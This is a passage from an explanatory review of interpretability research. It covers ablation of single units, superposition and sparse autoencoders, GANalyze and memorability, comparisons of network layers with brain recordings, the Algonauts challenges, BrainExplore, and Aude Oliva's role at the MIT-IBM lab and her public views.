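A label can describe a unit's responses accurately even if the unit has little effect on the network's answers. Researchers test that effect by ablation, in which they fix the unit's output at zero and measure what the network can no longer do.

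Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to question the attention that researchers gave to selective units. They measured how strongly each unit favoured one class of picture. If a unit's average activation is $a$ for its favourite class and $b$ for all the others, its class selectivity is

$$\frac{a-b}{a+b},$$

which is 1 for a unit that responds to only one class and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all of them. In a CNN trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was −0.428. Selective units thus tended to matter less, although most of this effect came from the early layers. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, selective units mattered no more than others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units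 might be misleading.

Class selectivity differs from detecting a concept, however. A unit that responds to every lamp might average 3 for bedrooms and 2 for other scenes, a selectivity of only 0.2. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that their results might not apply to units selective for features rather than classes.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides what a unit does. They removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on Places. Accuracy over all 365 scene classes fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point drop in one class lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one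 class.

Because there are 365 classes, the largest drop in accuracy on any one class will often look big partly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions, using the same kind of rotation as Network Dissection, and measured the largest drop again. Removing a unit lowered accuracy on particular classes more than removing a random direction did. This is good evidence that trained networks concentrate information about some classes in single units, and is compatible with Morcos's finding about overall accuracy.

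Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended the test to groups of units. Their project page lists Network Dissection among the work the study builds on. They ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier by how much removing each one hurt the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes. The top four turned out to detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The team then removed groups of units and tested the network on new photographs:

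| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 units lowered accuracy over all classes only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%. The pattern also held for the other scenes. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units left the network near chance for that class, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. Units that mattered to many classes also matched labelled concepts best.

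In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) switched units off and on in networks that generate pictures. Switching off 20 units could remove most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms, but only shrank tables and chairs. Switching on "door" units added doors to buildings but not to the sky, so a unit's effect also depended on the surrounding part of the picture.

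These experiments show that a trained network relies on certain units, but not that it had to develop them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by penalising class selectivity during training. A ResNet18 trained this way became over 2% more accurate, and a ResNet20 lost only about 2% accuracy when they reduced its selectivity almost to zero. A network can therefore do without class-selective units if it is trained to. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that these units do matter for learning early in ordinary training. Neither study tested units that detect concepts such as lamps or snow.

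Ablation also removes everything a unit does, including anything its label leaves out. If a "snow" unit also responds to white walls, the test can't show which response the network was using. For language models, Huang and colleagues used a more specific test. They took prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the activation of a neuron labelled "years" with its value for a different year. If the neuron represented the year, the model's answer should have changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons they tested played the roles described by their labels.

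### Units and other directions

Because some units are polysemantic, the concepts a network uses may not correspond to single units. A leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. Elhage and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks do this when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present at once.

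Consider a layer with two units and three features. Each feature has a direction, given by the values it produces in the two units:

$$w_1=(1,0),\quad w_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad w_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

To detect a feature, the next layer multiplies each unit's value by the matching component of that feature's direction, adds up the products and turns any negative result into zero. If only feature 2 is present, the sums for the three features are −½, 1 and −½, which become 0, 1 and 0. The network recovers the right answer although it has fewer units than features. But if features 1 and 2 are both present, the results are ½, ½ and 0, so each appears at half its real strength. This interference does little harm if the two rarely occur together.

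The second unit's value is positive for feature 2 and negative for feature 3, so neither feature's name would fully describe it. If there were at most two features, each could have had its own unit. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) states the general rule that feature directions can all be perpendicular only if there are no more features than units. Otherwise, some must overlap.

The rotation experiment in Network Dissection does not rule this out, because it compared units with random directions, and a unit can match a feature better than a random direction does without being the best direction to label. In a layer of 256 units, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 1/16, or 0.06, with the direction of any given feature, where 1 means that they coincide. A unit with a cosine of 0.7 would match the feature far better than that, but a direction with a cosine of 1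 would match it better still.

There is direct evidence that better directions exist, both from the learned directions in image networks described earlier and from GPT-2 XL. Bills and colleagues adjusted directions in GPT-2 XL to make them easier to explain. These reached an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for neurons in the same layer. But they had optimised the directions for that score, so the gap is little evidence of whether the model uses them.

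Sparse autoencoders search for such directions without using labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one, usually a language model. Its encoder converts a layer's activations $x$ into a much longer list of features $f$, most of them zero. Its decoder then tries to reconstruct the original activations:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

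Training makes $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping few features active at a time. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. According to *DECODE* (2026), a typical sparse autoencoder has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many to inspect by hand. Researchers therefore use language models to label them, much as OpenAI did with neurons. This work grew out of research on superposition. It faces the same labelling problem as Network Dissection, but that does not show that it descends from Network Dissection.

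The earlier problems with labels also reappear. Most methods label a feature either by what activates it or by its effect on the output. *From Input to Output* (2026) proposes an automated agent that describes how the two are connected. *DECODE* points out that an autoencoder may split one concept arbitrarily, so that two features respond to different mathematical terms for no discernible reason. Checking labels one at a time would not catch this, because each feature looks coherent by itself and gets a good score.

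Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, raised a more basic doubt about whether sparse autoencoders find the features a network actually uses. On artificial data built with known features, three of the four leading designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. On real networks, random baselines scored about as well as fully trained autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 in a test of editing the network's behaviour. Good scores on these tests therefore do not establish that a sparse autoencoder has found the network's features.

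## Comparing networks with people, and Oliva's views on trusting AI

The checks described so far test a label against the network it came from. Much of Oliva's own research instead compares networks with people, using what people remember and how their brains respond to pictures.

### GANalyze and memorable pictures

In 2015, Oliva, Khosla and others built MemNet, a CNN that predicts how memorable a picture is. Units whose activity correlated with high memorability tended to respond to people, faces and body parts, while those whose activity correlated with low memorability responded more to large regions of landscapes. This pattern does not explain why pictures of the same thing, such as a cheeseburger, differ in memorability.

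In *GANalyze* (2019), Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues, including Oliva, approached that problem with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of network that produces realistic pictures. Their generator, BigGAN, takes a list of random numbers $z$ and a class $y$, such as "cheeseburger", and produces a picture $G(z,y)$. Slightly different numbers give a slightly different cheeseburger. The team looked for one direction $\theta$ such that moving $z$ a distance $\alpha$ along it would raise MemNet's score, $A$, by $\alpha$. They chose the $\theta$ that minimised

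$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z,y,\alpha}\Big[\big(A(G(z+\alpha\theta,\,y))-(A(G(z,y))+\alpha)\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term is the changed picture's score, and the second is the target. If the original scores 0.70 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the target is 0.80. A changed picture that scores 0.77 adds 0.03² to the average. A negative $\alpha$ should make the picture less memorable.

The team tested the direction on 1,500 generated pictures from 750 classes, making five versions of each with $\alpha$ from −0.2 to 0.2. Increasing $\alpha$ by 0.1 raised MemNet's score by about 0.07 on average.

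They then tested people with a memory game in which online workers watched a series of 215 pictures, each for 0.6 seconds, and pressed a key whenever they saw a repeat. Sixty of the pictures reappeared after 34 to 139 others. No worker saw two versions of the same picture. Workers recognised more repeats with every increase in $\alpha$. According to the fitted model, the odds of recognising the most memorable version were about 2.2 times those for the least memorable one. For example, if people recognised 60% of the least memorable versions, they would recognise about 76% of the most memorable ones.

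Oddness probably does not explain why the altered pictures were easier to remember. The team showed workers a generated picture beside a real one and asked them to pick out the fake. Workers did equally well at every value of $\alpha$.

As $\alpha$ rose, the main object usually became larger, rounder or squarer, and closer to the centre. Pictures also became brighter, more colourful and less cluttered, objects that could plausibly be red often turned red, and dogs' eyes became more expressive. These changes show which features MemNet scores highly. The memory game shows that the changes together affect people, but not which of them matter, because they happened at the same time.

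Goetschalckx and colleagues tested object size separately by finding a direction that enlarged the object by about as much as the MemNet direction had. Enlarging the object this way also improved people's memory, but the effect across the full range was about a quarter as large in log odds. Making pictures more beautiful, as scored by a model of aesthetics, helped memory less than moving them in the MemNet direction did.

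BigGAN can't generate realistic people, so the experiment provides little evidence about the faces and bodies that MemNet's units detected. The experiment also kept each picture's class fixed, so it couldn't measure differences between classes, such as people being more memorable than trees.

*Discovering Multiple and Diverse Directions for Cognitive Image Properties* (2022) later reported that its method raised the memorability score by 0.90 per unit of $\alpha$, against 0.52 for GANalyze. This is better control of the scoring model's output, but testing whether people remember the pictures better would take another memory game. *CogBlender* (2026) aims for similar control over memorability and emotion in generators that make images from written descriptions.

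### Comparing network layers with the brain

A network and a brain produce very different signals, so researchers can't compare them number by number. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* (Cichy, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) compared the relationships between pictures instead. Oliva was the study's last author.

They recorded the brains of 15 people looking at 118 photographs of objects. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow and shows where the brain responds. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields and shows when it responds, to the millisecond. The team also ran the photographs through an eight-layer CNN that they had trained to recognise 683 kinds of object. The comparison, called representational similarity analysis, has three steps:

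1. For every pair of photographs, measure how differently a network layer responds to the two. With 118 photographs, there are 6,903 pairs.
2. Do the same for the brain, at each location in the fMRI data and each millisecond of the MEG data. For MEG, the difference was how accurately a classifier could tell the two photographs apart from the recording.
3. Correlate the network's list of differences with the brain's.

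Suppose a layer responds similarly to a dog and a cat but very differently to a car. If the brain signal at some location follows the same pattern, the correlation is high. No unit has to resemble a brain cell, because the method doesn't match individual units with individual cells.

Early layers matched only regions at the back of the brain, where visual processing begins. Later layers also matched regions further forward, along both of the brain's main visual pathways. In the MEG data, later layers tended to match the brain's response at later times, with a correlation of 0.35 between a layer's position and the time of its best match. This pattern was strong in the last four layers but weakly reversed in the first four.

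Cichy and colleagues also tested what produced this ordering by training the same design in different ways:

| Network | Correlation between layer position and timing |
|---|---|
| Trained on scenes | 0.44 |
| Trained on objects | 0.35 |
| Trained on photographs with random labels | −0.01 |
| Trained on noise images | −0.04 |
| Untrained | −0.60 |

Only the networks trained on real categories had layers in the same order as the brain's responses. But all these networks, including the untrained one, had some significant correlation with brain activity. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the untrained network matched brain activity better than the one trained on objects. Correlation with brain activity is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to see as people do. The ordering is better evidence, although a correlation of 0.35 is modest.

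### The Algonauts Project

The Algonauts Project is a recurring competition in which teams build models to predict people's brain responses. The 2019 edition used still images. *The Algonauts Project 2021 Challenge* moved to short videos of everyday events and to responses across the whole brain. *The Algonauts Project 2023 Challenge* used the Natural Scenes Dataset, then the largest collection of brain responses to photographs of natural scenes.

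The 2025 edition used films with sound and dialogue. Oliva was one of the organisers who described it in *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (Gifford, Bersch and colleagues, 2025). Four people had each spent almost 80 hours in an fMRI scanner watching the sitcom *Friends* and several films. Teams trained their models on 65 hours of these recordings and could test them on another season of *Friends*, but the final ranking depended only on two hours of unfamiliar films. To score a model, the organisers correlated its predicted response with the real one in each of 1,000 brain regions and averaged the results.

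The organisers' own simple model scored 0.20 on *Friends* but only 0.09 on the unfamiliar films. The leading teams did much better than that on the films, according to Scotti and Tripathy (2025), in *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners*:

| Place | Team | Main design | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meta AI | Transformer | 0.2146 |
| 2 | Max Planck (VIBE) | Transformers | 0.2096 |
| 3 | Max Planck (SDA) | Recurrent networks | 0.2094 |
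| 4 | MedARC | Convolutions and linear layers | 0.2085 |

Scotti and Tripathy belonged to the fourth-placed team. All the top teams took features from existing models of images, sound and language, and averaged the predictions of many models. Scotti and Tripathy concluded that how teams averaged these predictions decided the winner, and that the choice of architecture hardly mattered. The scores are averages, and some regions were much easier to predict than others. The third-placed team reached 0.63 in its best region. Brain recordings are also noisy, so even a perfect model would score below 1.

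Gifford and colleagues acknowledged that a model can predict the brain better without explaining it better. A prediction model learns to convert a network's features into brain signals. If the network and the brain both carry information about whether a face is present, the network's features can help predict the brain's signals, even if the two detect faces in completely different ways.

The results support this. A transformer and a purely linear model scored almost the same, though they can't both be accurate accounts of how the brain works. The second-placed team also found that its predictions improved slightly when the model could use moments of the film that the viewer had not yet seen.

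Prediction still has scientific uses. A theory that predicts badly is probably wrong or incomplete. Unfamiliar films test it more strictly than another season of the same sitcom. Researchers can also use a good model to estimate responses to pictures nobody has seen in a scanner, then check the interesting cases in people.

The 2025 results are the latest. The next edition covers video games, which involve decisions and learning as well as watching. In the announcement, Gifford lists Oliva among the organisers and says the competition will run from the end of 2026 until summer 2027.

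### BrainExplore

Oliva and Torralba returned to automatic labelling with *BrainExplore* (Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2025), which labels patterns of brain activity. The paper cites Network Dissection among the work showing that researchers can automatically find concepts in a network's activations.

The data came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each saw about 10,000 photographs. An fMRI scan divides the brain into small volumes called voxels. One voxel can respond to many concepts, much like a polysemantic unit, so the team looked for patterns across voxels. They used several methods, including sparse autoencoders, to express each response in a brain region as a weighted sum of patterns. They also used a model to predict each person's responses to about 120,000 more photographs.

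To label the patterns, the team built a list of concepts. They took the patterns whose top pictures looked most alike, then used one AI model to caption those pictures and another to propose what the captions had in common. After they merged duplicates, about 1,300 concepts remained, including "open mouth". They then used a model that handles both images and text to judge which concepts applied to each photograph.

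This gave the team a dataset like Broden, except that AI models had supplied both the concepts and the labels. The team could now score any pattern against any concept by taking the 0.2% of pictures with the strongest responses for that pattern and calculating the share that showed the concept. For rare concepts, the score was raised by up to a factor of two. Wasserman and colleagues calculated separate scores for real and predicted responses, then averaged them.

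With sparse autoencoders, about 9,000 patterns scored above 0.5, but many matched the same concepts. They covered an average of only 219 different concepts per person, compared with 86 for single voxels. Combining sparse autoencoders with independent component analysis raised the number to 250, or 19% of the list. Some patterns in a region known for responding to bodies matched quite specific concepts, such as surfing or brushing teeth.

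The results agree with earlier neuroscience in several ways. Known face regions matched faces, and known place regions matched scenes. In six of the nine regions tested, the concepts found in all eight people overlapped more than expected by chance. In the other three, the overlap was not statistically significant.

The labels for individual patterns are less certain. For real responses, the top 0.2% is only about 20 of a person's 10,000 pictures, and the team used half of these pictures to choose labels and half to test them. Because of the adjustment for rare concepts, a label could reach 0.5 when only a quarter of the top pictures showed it. Without the predicted responses, sparse autoencoders found 104 concepts instead of 219, so some of the gain could reflect the prediction model rather than the brain.

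Wasserman and colleagues noted that the AI-generated picture labels can be wrong, and that targeted experiments will be needed to confirm new patterns. Researchers also cannot switch off one of these patterns in a healthy volunteer to find out what the brain uses it for, as they can with a unit in a network.

### The MIT-IBM lab

The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, which Oliva co-directed, partly funded BrainExplore. MIT and IBM founded the lab in September 2017, and MIT named Torralba its first MIT director that month. IBM committed $240 million over ten years, including $90 million for research at MIT, according to MIT News' *New leadership for MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab*.

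Oliva later took over from Torralba, though the exact date is unclear. She was co-director by autumn 2020, and MIT's annual report for 2020–21 (2021) lists her and David Cox of IBM as the lab's leaders, with Torralba on the steering committee.

On 29 April 2026, the lab became the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab. It added quantum computing and now has three areas: AI, algorithms and quantum. Oliva and Cox remained co-directors, according to MIT and IBM's *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI*. Jacob Andreas, who helped develop the compositional and natural-language labels for units, co-leads the AI area.

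The lab also studies trust in AI more directly. *Charting the future of AI, from safer answers to faster thinking* (Hinkel, 2025) describes a project that examined when probes, small networks that flag a language model's untrustworthy answers, are reliable. Oliva was not named among that project's researchers, but she advised another that built a dataset of more than 200,000 charts, paired with the code to draw them, to teach AI models to read charts.

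### Oliva's public statements

In public, Oliva has argued most consistently that AI researchers can learn from studying people. At Stanford HAI's *2020 Fall Conference on Triangulating Intelligence*, she discussed training networks on three-second videos of actions and using brain imaging to find out when and where the brain processes what people see and hear. Stanford HAI quotes her as saying that there was "a lot of 'gold' in basic neuroscience knowledge" for AI models, and that "we are learning the many common principles between human and AI cognition."

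That last remark goes further than her own brain comparisons can establish, since similar responses can come from different processes. She put the idea more cautiously, as a design goal, in the abstract of a talk, *Incorporating Insights from Cognitive Science into AI*. She proposed models "closer to how humans register scenes and events", and to how they direct their attention and remember what is important. The Prairie Institute's *France is AI [talks]* (2021) lists a talk by Oliva with the same title on 7 April 2021.

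In an undated brochure for her MIT CSAIL research group, *Computational Perception & Cognition*, Oliva said that computer scientists were reaching in six months the milestones that once took them six years. She expected this pace to bring several technological revolutions within a decade. The brochure gives no measurements to support the comparison. It mentions news from November 2019, so it is no older than that.

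Oliva also spoke at an industry event, probably in 2023, which the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab described in *Creating space for the evolution of generative and trustworthy AI*. She said generative AI and foundation models, large models adaptable to many tasks, were "going to impact almost everything we do in computing". She included trustworthy AI in an overview of the lab's research, and said good ideas from neuroscience and cognitive science were influencing that research. She was not worried that graduate students might lack computing power, because they could find ways to make models smaller and publish the results. Torralba and IBM's Aleksandra Mojsilovic led the session on trust and explanation, so the detailed views on those subjects are theirs.

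Oliva's views on interpretability and trust are harder to find. On 17 January 2023, she and Kevin Hogan of MIT's Technology Licensing Office held a public conversation about the "strength and fragility" of AI. The announcement from MIT (2023) lists biased data and the interpretability of AI's output among the topics, but does not report what either speaker thought about them. In the 2026 launch announcement, MIT and IBM jointly call reliability, transparency and trust essential for AI used in business, but Oliva, in her own quotation there, uses the word "trusted" only for their collaboration.

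No public position of Oliva's on catastrophic risk from AI or on AI regulation turned up, although a limited search could have missed one.
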